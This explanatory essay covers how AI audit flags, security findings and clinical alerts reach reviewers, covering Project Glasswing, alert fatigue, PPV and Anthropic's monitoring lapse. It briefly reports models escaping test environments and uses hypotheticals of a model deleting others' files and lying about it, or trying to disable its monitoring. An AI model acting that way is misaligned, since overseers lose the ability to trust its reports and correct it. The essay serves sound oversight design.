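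Anthropic does not publish a comparison of the judge model's scores with human ratings for every transcript. Software security offers a better record of how well AI models rate severity. In Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, the company and its partners use Mythos Preview to find software flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes up to three separate severity ratings for each flaw, from Claude, an outside security firm, and the software's maintainers.

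The model's severity ratings often differ from those of reviewers and maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical, so more than a quarter of the total were real flaws that the model had rated too severely. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports secondhand an analysis that found a wider gap, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Part of that gap may arise because Anthropic prioritizes reporting the flaws that seem most serious.

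These comparisons mostly test whether the model overstated severity. By May, it had rated about 6,200 of its 23,019 findings high or critical, and reviewers concentrated on those. The figures don't show how many serious flaws it rated medium or low. Underrating a flaw is the more dangerous mistake for someone who uses the ranking to decide what to read.

### A backlog of real flaws

Project Glasswing also shows what happens when AI models find problems faster than people can fix them. It is in some ways a closer comparison than the hospitals, because an expert has to study each case, decide whether it is real and design a repair. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the program's totals for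 May, and Anthropic (2026) published newer totals in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In just over five months, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws and maintainers patched about 530 more. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number not known to be patched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

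Possible flaws also wait in a queue before Anthropic reports them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,862 reports after such a review and 3,225 without one, some of them because maintainers asked for unreviewed findings. It says that human review limits the pace, and that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

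VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reaches a harsher verdict, based on only 217 fixes. KIberblick points out that this figure counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629 flaws. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does.

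Some maintainers also received more than one report of the same flaw, in effect getting repeated reminders. In VulnCheck's figures, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September 8 and November 2. Anthropic uses that label for a finding that turns out to be the same flaw as another of its own findings, though VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Many of these duplicates had already gone out to maintainers, and removing them made the November total of reports lower than October's.

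Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. But flaws can also remain unpatched for other reasons. In May, Anthropic noted that many reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before publication, and that it was probably missing some patches. Maintainers may also leave a flaw unpatched because they think it is unlikely to matter.

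### What more and better reports did to curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have faced this pressure as recipients of reports. They had closed their bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws, after a run of worthless AI-written reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says the reports began to improve in about March. By May, the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and the quality of the reports was higher than ever.

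Better reports meant more work. Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, says each one requires checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the mistake entered the code, writing a public explanation and corresponding with the reporter. This took up almost all his days. Górny, who packages software for the Linux distribution Gentoo, similarly writes in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that even after people discard the junk, they have to rank the remaining reports and check that the proposed fixes don't break something else.

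A backlog of this kind can form without overload or desensitization. If a team can handle 30 reports a month and receives 60, half of them will wait, however carefully the team reads. The share it handles falls, but the total stays at 30, whereas in the reminder calculation the total eventually falls. At curl, the total was still rising in May. Halfway through a release cycle, the project already had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication. The maintainers kept up by working longer hours and putting other work aside, and Stenberg thought he might soon have to cut back.

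If capacity is fixed, the order in which people take cases matters more than the number of cases. Extra trivial reports do little harm if people can recognize them at a glance, but a lot if that takes hours, as it often does with AI-found flaws. When Mythos Preview first scanned curl, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms.

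Reports can be difficult to handle even when they are accurate. In a post about one AI scanning effort, Stenberg wrote that 41 of 45 findings identified real problems. Eleven were still unfixed, and he considered the problems so trivial that curl might reconsider taking part. No user had ever run into most of them. The project has since started to ration its attention by severity. According to KIberblick, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues since October 26, and keeps the confidential process for serious ones.

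Organizations that found flaws in their own software fixed them much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because these companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a formal reporting process.

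An AI developer that audits its own model is more like Mozilla than curl, since it employs the people who would make the repairs. But it usually can't fix one behavior at a time, the way a programmer corrects one line of code. It has to change the training or the safeguards and then test the whole model again, and it probably has time for only a few such rounds before a planned release. It may therefore have to choose which cases to address in the next round, even when each would justify a repair.

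## How a case reaches someone who can act on it

Once a developer has picked out its most serious failure cases, it still has to get them to people who can act on them. People often call a noticeable warning "salient", but that word covers four things a designer can change separately: when the warning appears, where it appears, who receives it, and how hard it is to ignore. An obvious warning is of little use if it goes to someone who cannot act on it.

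### Timing and recipient in hospitals

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites. The doctors said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One doctor, who had opened a chart "with a very specific goal", closed an alert about updating the resuscitation plan. The doctors also reported more alert fatigue at the end of a shift, when work had piled up, and at the very beginning, when they did not yet know enough about their patients to respond properly.

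The recipient also mattered. Doctors gave low priority to alerts that went to a whole team because, as one put it, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". But one doctor was always grateful for alerts about the drugs that patients take home, because that doctor would be legally responsible for a mistake. When a doctor ordered a drug on a colleague's instructions, the software warned the doctor rather than the colleague who had made the decision, and the doctor tended to click through the warnings automatically.

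The alerts also competed for doctors' attention with pagers, emails, WhatsApp messages, phone calls and colleagues who came to find them on the ward. Doctors often dealt with the alerts last, and one assumed that an automated message was less urgent than one from a person. New doctors picked up these habits by watching colleagues complain about alerts and dismiss them.

Interviews like these are a good way to find reasons but a poor way to measure how much each one matters. The doctors were volunteers, all of them junior and working in urban hospitals, and Newton and colleagues did not compare the doctors' accounts with the software's logs.

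*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a badly timed alert performed in a randomized trial at 15 primary care clinics. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It offered a drug order and a blood test, both already ticked, and an optional electronic consultation with a kidney specialist. The designers chose that moment because it was the only point common to every doctor's routine when the doctor could prescribe the drug.

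The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and put it off until the next visit 14.6% of the time. Every alert offered the specialist consultation, but no doctor signed an order for one from within the alert. One doctor commented that it was too early to answer because they had never met the patient, and another asked the hospital to remove an alert "THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Some said the alert should have gone to someone else because a specialist was managing the patient's condition.

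Yet doctors took a recommended action for 49.9% of patients in the alert group and 34.6% in the comparison group, and blood pressure improved significantly more with the alert. Samal and colleagues suggest that doctors remembered the advice and placed the order later, outside the alert. This fits the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding it. They planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, all sensible things to do before prescribing.

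The alert's poor timing therefore meant that many doctors did not respond immediately, but it still had some effect. The trial did not test a better-timed alert, so it cannot show how much larger the effect might have been. The doctors were also about to see the patient, so they could use the advice within minutes, whereas a training team that receives a transcript between two projects may not make a relevant decision for weeks.

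### How hard a warning is to pass over

Passive alerts, such as an icon beside a drug's name, are the easiest to overlook because they don't require an answer. Users have to answer or close an interruptive alert before they can continue working, and a hard stop blocks the action. The doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed mostly missed passive alerts, but sometimes missed interruptive ones too. One doctor said that color and typeface stop helping once the same alert has appeared 20 times in a day.

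Some doctors judged an alert's importance by how hard it was to dismiss. One reasoned that an alert that really mattered would have no "not now" button. Doctors welcomed having to give a reason for overriding important alerts, because it made them at least skim the text.

Two randomized trials led by Brian Strom and published in 2010 suggest that requiring an answer may add much less than blocking the action. Both concerned warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause dangerous bleeding when combined with certain other drugs. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* tested warnings about ordering warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the ordinary passive ones.

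The other trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, involved 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia. The software came close to blocking orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Strom and colleagues counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the hard-stop group, 57.2% of 194 alerts succeeded, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group, which followed the hospitals' standard practice.

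The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, about one delay per 50 alerts. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial was too small to show whether the alert would have prevented enough serious bleeds to justify these delays.

The two trials involved different drugs, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed entirely to how forceful the warnings were. Clinicians may also have taken the first warning less seriously because anti-inflammatory painkillers are so familiar. Still, requiring an extra click apparently did not persuade clinicians, whereas a block changed what they ordered whether or not they found the warning convincing.

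The review *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) found that hard stops generally improved the care they targeted. However, studies also reported delays, more frequent alerts, and clinicians who took another route to avoid the blocked one. Avoidance is a particular problem because the other route may have no warning.

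Pressure to respond to an alert can also lead people to respond wrongly. Samal and colleagues describe their blood pressure alert as a hard stop, although doctors could override it by giving a reason or postpone it without giving one. They found four cases in which a doctor had apparently signed a drug order by mistake. In one, the patient noticed a drug on their list that they had never taken, and the doctor said it might have been a misunderstanding.

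### The same warning overnight and during code review

Software developers are a closer comparison, because they receive automatic warnings about something they are building and can change it before release. Many of these warnings come from static analyzers, which look for mistakes in code without running it. At large companies, a colleague typically also reads each proposed change before it joins the shared code, a step called code review.

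Facebook's Infer analyzer offers a comparison. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues explain that they first ran Infer every night on all the code for the company's Android apps. They read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's warnings were false alarms.

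The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and showed the warnings during code review. The share of reported issues that developers fixed rose to over 70%, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms hadn't changed.

Distefano and colleagues offer two explanations. A developer who has moved on to other work has to stop and remember how the old code works, while one in the middle of a review already has it in mind. It can also be hard to find the right person to fix an old mistake, because whoever made it may have left the company. During code review, the obvious person to tell is whoever wrote the change.

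This was not a controlled experiment, and the two sets of warnings differed in more than timing. The nightly run covered old code as well as new. If an app has worked for a year despite a supposed mistake, a developer has some reason to think the mistake is harmless, and changing working code is risky. So part of the rise may reflect which mistakes Infer reported. But the rise, from almost zero to over 70%, is large enough that timing may well have mattered too.

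Google had similar trouble with warnings outside its developers' normal routine. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), the company ran an analyzer called FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard that few people used. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers set aside time to work through the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 1,746 and fixed 640, so at least 1,106 of the bug reports did not lead to a fix.

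Although the engineers had time that week and the company had asked them to pay attention to the warnings, they fixed only 16% of those they reviewed. Sadowski and colleagues concluded that many of the mistakes were real but not important enough to fix. Better presentation can therefore get engineers to consider a warning without giving them a reason to fix a trivial problem.

Google later built Tricorder, which shows warnings from many analyzers during code review. Reviewers can click "Please fix" on warnings they agree with, and anyone can click "Not useful" on warnings they find unhelpful. Sadowski and colleagues report more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day. These counts do not give a fix rate comparable to Infer's, because developers can ignore a warning without clicking either button.

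If complaints about an analyzer rise above 10%, the Tricorder team turns it off until its author improves it. This makes the author responsible for the quality of the warnings, whereas in many hospitals doctors put up with bad alerts. An AI developer could likewise suspend an audit scenario if reviewers keep marking its transcripts as useless. But a fixed 10% limit would be a mistake for the most dangerous behaviors. A scenario that produces 20 useless transcripts and one of a model trying to disable its monitoring is worth keeping, provided its transcripts go to specialists who expect false alarms.

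Developers' opinions of a warning also varied with its timing. Google surveyed developers who saw a problem while compiling their code (turning it into a runnable program) and others who were sent a fix for the same kind of problem in code already in use. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, and the second only 21%. Code in use has usually survived testing, so the second group may have been partly right. Developers could show the same skepticism about a failure found in a finished AI model, especially if earlier versions behaved similarly without causing an obvious disaster.

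### Four presentations of one failure

Suppose that during an audit, a model is told to free up disk space, deletes a colleague's files, and then reports that it removed only temporary ones. The developer could present this case in at least four ways.

| Presentation | When it arrives | Who receives it | What it takes to pass over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row in a score table | When someone compiles the results | Everyone who reads the table | Nothing |
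| Readable transcript | When a reviewer opens it | The reviewer | Closing the file |
| Ticket with a named owner | When the reviewer files it | One person or team | Leaving it open, or giving a reason to close it |
| Blocked release | When the model reaches the release gate | Whoever can approve the release | Deciding openly to go ahead |

The score table reaches the most people, but its averages almost entirely hide the individual case. Everyone also shares responsibility for the table, as with an alert sent to a whole hospital team, so no one in particular has to act on it. Listing the worst sessions beside each average, with links to the transcripts, would take little work and at least show readers that there are individual cases to read.

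Anyone who reads the transcript to the end is unlikely to miss the deletion and the false report, but that reader is usually a researcher who ran the audit and does not control training or the release. The junior doctors who preferred alerts of about ten words would probably recommend putting a short summary on top, saying that the model deleted files it did not own and lied about it. The full transcript still has to be easy to find, because whoever decides on a repair needs to check what happened.

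A ticket makes one person responsible, which should help with the problem of shared alerts. However, the issues from Infer's nightly run also had named owners, who ignored nearly all of them. An owner also needs the time and authority to fix the failure, and preferably gets the ticket while already working on the relevant part of the model.

The nearest equivalent to code review is probably the moment when a team changes a model's training. Suppose the team starts rewarding the model more for finishing tasks quickly. The developer can run the same scenarios on snapshots from before and after the change. If the deletions appear only in the later snapshot, the developer can send the transcripts to the people who made the change, who still remember why they made it and can reverse it before much further training depends on it. Red-teaming done late in development loses this advantage.

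The comparison with code is weaker for finding the cause of a failure. Infer can point to a line of code, and the company's records show who wrote it. A transcript shows what the model did, but not which of many training examples or rewards caused it. If several teams changed the training between two snapshots, each can reasonably suspect the others. Testing more snapshots would narrow the search, but it would take more computing power and produce more transcripts to read. A developer may therefore need someone whose job is to find the right owner for each case before anyone can be expected to fix it.

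Of the ways to present a failure case, blocking a release is the hardest to ignore and the most disruptive when the case is wrong. Google's rules for blocking code are a useful guide. A check can stop code from compiling only if it produces almost no false alarms and the mistake it catches is easy to fix, and engineers first correct every existing instance in the company's code. Failure cases from an audit rarely meet those conditions. The judge model may have misclassified the transcript, the repair may take another round of training, and a milder version of the behavior probably exists in models already in use.

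If every alarming transcript could block a release, staff would soon look for ways to avoid this, such as recording cases as less severe. A developer could instead block releases only for a short list of behaviors agreed on in advance, and require a written answer from a named manager for other serious cases. Evidence from hospitals suggests that the written answer alone would have a limited effect. Requiring one would at least bring the case to someone with authority and leave a record of who decided to go ahead, which a score table does not do.

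Hard stops make more sense where an unnecessary stop does little harm. After models got out of their test environments, Anthropic built software that detects attempts to escape or probe such an environment, or unexpected access to the internet. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A false alarm interrupts one test task, which staff can run again. Stopping a launch on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

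### Flags that reached nobody

A flagged case may pass through several steps before it reaches someone who can act on it, and each step can lose cases. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude. AI models flag suspicious behavior, a second stage filters out common false alarms and summarizes the rest, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand and pass some on. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the real problems.

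Without such a filter, the researchers would have far more cases than they could read, so losing some cases is probably unavoidable. Mowshowitz argues that random losses would be tolerable, since a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still be caught eventually. But the filter may consistently discard the same kind of behavior, and then more examples of it would not help.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a more complete failure, in which filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on conversations with contractors hired through outside vendors to give feedback on the models. The filters monitor real conversations and are not a red-teaming tool, but their flags, like audit transcripts, need to reach a reviewer.

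The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026, affecting roughly 50,000 people. A setting intended only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags. Conversations that should have raised a flag were therefore never recorded as flagged, and nothing reached the reviewers.

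In the first section's product, P(seen) was zero, so it made no difference how convincing the flags would have been or how ready the reviewers were to act. The failure was also hard for reviewers to notice, because they would have received no flags from this traffic whether the recording was off or every contractor had behaved perfectly.

Anthropic could check the conversations afterward only because it had kept the transcripts. It had its model Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially dangerous uses.

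The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), argues that the gap was serious whatever the outcome, because a critical safeguard had suppressed its own log for eleven months. Anthropic also took the gap seriously, writing that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its previous risk report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

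Hospital researchers routinely separate the two functions that Anthropic's setting combined. In both the kidney injury trial and the blood pressure trial, the software did not show alerts for patients in the comparison group but still logged when they would have appeared. An AI developer can do the same, so that staff with a good reason to turn off blocking do not also turn off logging. It can also test the whole route from time to time by sending a harmless message that should raise a flag and checking that the flag reaches a reviewer.

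## Whether reviewers believe a flagged case

A flag can reach the right person at the right moment and still change nothing because that person thinks it is wrong. The person is often right, so a developer should want reviewers with calibrated trust, meaning that their confidence in a flag matches the chance that it is right. If 70% of a judge model's most serious flags turn out to be real failures, a reviewer who knows nothing else about the next such flag should be about 70% confident that it is real.

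Psychologists can measure how far people fall short of this. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people decided whether an AI's answers were correct, using the confidence level that came with each answer. The researchers grouped the trials by the AI's confidence and calculated the average gap between how often the AI was right and how often people believed it:

gap = sum over groups of (share of trials in the group) × |AI's accuracy − share of answers people believed|

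Suppose an AI gives half of its answers with 90% confidence, and people believe 90% of those answers but only 60% are correct. The gap between belief and accuracy for that half is 0.3. If the other half has no gap, the overall gap is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. In the experiment the gap shrank over successive trials, so people can learn how far to trust an AI's stated confidence. Reviewers of audit transcripts could learn this too, but only if someone finds out which flags were right and tells them.

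### Why an accurate judge model can still be mostly wrong when it flags

The share of flagged cases that are real failures is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

The share of flagged cases that are real failures, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common real failures are and how accurate the judge model is. Suppose an audit produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain a real failure. The judge model catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other transcripts. It then flags 45 real failures and 199 harmless transcripts, so the PPV is 45 ÷ 244, or about 18%. The judge model classified 98% of all transcripts correctly, yet more than four in five of its flags are false. Google's Tricorder team turns off an analyzer when complaints exceed 10%, so it would probably not tolerate this many false flags.

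Flagged transcripts with a PPV of 18% are still well worth reading. Reading all 244 at 20 minutes each takes about 81 hours and finds 45 failures, or one every 1.8 hours. Reading transcripts at random finds one about every 67 hours.

The PPV also falls when the tested model improves. If only five of the 10,000 transcripts contain a real failure, the same judge model catches four or five of them and still wrongly flags about 200, so the PPV drops to 2%. Reviewers could easily conclude that the judge model had become worse.

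A developer can raise the PPV by checking the flagged transcripts a second time. The figures in the table apply to a second check that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong about a transcript that the first check got wrong.

| | Real failures | Harmless transcripts | Share that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
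| Flagged once | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Flagged twice | 40.5 | 4 | 91% |

Requiring both models to flag a case raises the number of missed failures from five to between nine and ten. For most purposes the higher PPV is worth that, but it depends largely on the assumption that the two models make errors independently. Two language models have probably learned from much of the same text and may misread the same things, such as a threat that a user asked for as part of a novel. If the second model wrongly confirms half of the 199 false flags instead of 2%, the PPV after both checks is only 29%. A developer therefore needs people to read a sample of the cases both models flagged to find out how often they made the same mistake.

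### How people respond to false alarms

People who have experienced many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, a habit called probability matching. The rest responded to all alarms or none.

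Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of PPVs. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while an alarm flagged containers of supposedly faulty product. The students could send a container back or let it pass, but could not check whether an alarm was true. PPVs ranged from 10% to 90% across groups, and the researchers told each group how reliable its alarms were.

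By the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% of them were true, and to almost all when 70% or 90% were true. The averages again looked like probability matching, but individual students behaved differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically all.

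Ignoring every alarm sounds negligent, but it can produce the most correct decisions. With a PPV of 30%, a student who ignores all alarms is right about 70% of them. One who responds to a random 30% is right about 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. This only makes sense if a missed fault costs no more than an unnecessary response, as in the experiment, where students lost two points for either mistake. In general, responding is worthwhile when

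PPV > C ÷ (C + M)

where C is the cost of responding to a false alarm and M is the cost of ignoring a true one. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. If ignoring a true alarm is 19 times as costly, it is 5%. A flag with an 18% chance of being right can therefore justify 20 minutes of reading without justifying a delayed release.

In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds away from their other work. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only one alarm in ten was true, students checked most alarms, and none ignored nearly all of them. These students made the right decision for 98% of alarms, compared with 82% for students whose alarms were true 70% of the time. The students with the more accurate alarms more often trusted them without checking, and so acted on false ones.

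A third experiment nearly doubled the time each check took, to about 14 seconds, and again few students ignored their alarms. A fourth added another task, and the extra workload did affect how students responded. The students worked in short sessions, and a check always gave them a definite answer. A researcher reading a transcript spends much longer and may still be unsure afterward. Still, the experiments suggest that making flags easier to check may improve reviewers' responses more than modestly reducing false alarms. A simple first step would be to have the judge model identify the exact messages behind its score.

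The effect of false alarms also depends on the task. Braking briefly for no reason, for example, does a driver little harm. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) describes earlier research on drivers as mixed. Many experiments found that false alarms reduced people's response, but in some driving simulators warnings helped people brake sooner even though more than 20% were false.

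Hospital clinicians can disbelieve almost all the automated warnings they see. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the same drug after the hospital recorded the allergy, presumably without serious trouble, so a large share of the alerts were probably false.

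Clinicians overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. This may have been reasonable if the serious alerts were false just as often. But doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they could often predict a false alert and would pick a meaningless reason to close it, and someone who decides before reading an alert cannot tell whether it is true.

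### Two warnings of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients do better when they receive antibiotics early, so hospitals use software to predict who has sepsis or is about to develop it. Clinicians responded very differently to two of these systems.

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, about 12% of whom had sepsis. It caught 33% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709. Of the patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

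That last number is also relevant to whether doctors believe the alerts. A doctor learns nothing from a correct alert about a patient already on antibiotics, and may remember it as another useless interruption. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites research in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% once researchers excluded data from after doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model had apparently learned to recognize what doctors do when they already suspect sepsis.

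The University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the pause came three to four weeks after the university's first COVID-19 patient arrived. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, but even correct alerts are hard to deal with on a ward full of very sick people.

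Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found it clearly better than the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

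The other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), comes from Johns Hopkins University. It screened 469,419 patient visits at five of the university's hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020.

| | Epic, original version | Epic, revised version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where tested | University of Michigan | Four health systems | Five Johns Hopkins hospitals |
| Visits with sepsis | 7% | 2% to 7% | 2% |
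| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 60%, set by the researchers | 82% |
| Flagged patients with sepsis (PPV) | 12% | 13% to 26% | 25% |

The researchers did not all define sepsis the same way, so small differences between the columns mean little. But TREWS clearly did better than Epic's original model, even though sepsis was less common among TREWS's patients, which makes a high PPV harder to achieve. TREWS is also the only one of the three tested where it was developed.

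Clinicians recorded a judgment on 89% of TREWS alerts. Mirugwe reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives the same figure and attributes it to Yale, but AgileMD sells a competing system. The 13% and 89% are also only roughly comparable, because acknowledging an alert is different from judging it.

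Only 25% of TREWS alerts were correct, so clinicians will engage with warnings that are usually wrong. Mirugwe gives much of the credit to the nurses and doctors who helped design the system, but acknowledges that the two systems differ in many other ways. Before switching TREWS on, the developers explained it to clinicians at each hospital and ran a pilot. Clinicians could open an alert to see the analysis behind it. Those who had recently judged another TREWS alert were 22% more likely to judge the next one within three hours, although willingness to use the system could explain both. Prompt judgments were less likely when there had been many alerts over the previous day.

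How often an alert seems wrong also depends on what people count. Epic's models produce a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can be flagged many times. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the revised model's PPV was 2% to 4%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also found about 24 false alerts for every true one by this method. Nurses experience alerts one at a time, so this lower figure may be closer to how reliable the system feels to them. An audit that flags dozens of near-identical transcripts could also seem unreliable if a reviewer decides early on that they are false.

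The TREWS clinicians also provided a real second check. Of the alerts they judged, they confirmed 71% of those about patients who had sepsis and about 25% of those about patients who did not. Real cases therefore made up 51% of the alerts they confirmed, compared with 27% of all the alerts they judged. The improvement is useful but much smaller than in the idealized example, because the clinicians were less accurate than the imaginary second model and had to decide before all the information was available.

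Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis. Wanting other evidence is sensible, but a warning system adds the most in cases that people would not recognize by themselves. Researchers may likewise believe a transcript of a model flattering a user, a familiar failure, more readily than one of a model doing something unexpected.

When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours earlier than when clinicians dismissed the alert or didn't judge it. Mirugwe also cites Adams and colleagues (2022), who linked TREWS to fewer deaths. Neither result comes from a randomized comparison. Doctors probably confirm the clearest cases fastest and would have treated many of them quickly anyway, so the benefit of believing the alert may be smaller than it appears.

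### When the judge model may be wrong

A reviewer may doubt an AI failure case because they suspect the judge model misread the transcript. The share of flagged cases that reviewers confirm varies widely. In Project Glasswing, about nine in ten of the software flaws that reviewers assessed were real. Anthropic's staff read 62 flagged contractor conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

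The two results are compatible. Real flaws are common in large programs, and an AI model can often test a suspected flaw by running the code before reporting it. Serious attempts to build biological weapons are extremely rare among paid contractors, so even a good judge model would produce mostly false flags there. The PPV of an audit that deliberately provokes bad behavior probably falls between the two, and it will vary by behavior. A reviewer therefore learns little about a particular flag from a single published accuracy figure for the judge model.

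A common remedy is to use several judge models. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to its open auditing tool, Anthropic had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score each transcript separately. It also used two auditor models, so 181 seed instructions produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each tested model on each behavior. Using judges from different companies should at least limit the effect of one judge scoring its own company's models too leniently, though the judges can still share mistakes.

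Averaging the judges' scores can hide how much they disagree. On Petri 2.0's scale from 0 to 1, three scores of 0.3 have the same average as two scores of 0 and one of 0.9. In the second case, either one judge is badly wrong or two missed something serious, so a person should read that transcript first.

### When people disagree about what counts as harm

A reviewer can accept the judge model's account of what happened and still not consider it a failure. A similar disagreement arose in medicine over Epic's sepsis prediction tool. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a Michigan researcher said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Each side could report correct figures for the same tool and reach opposite conclusions about it.

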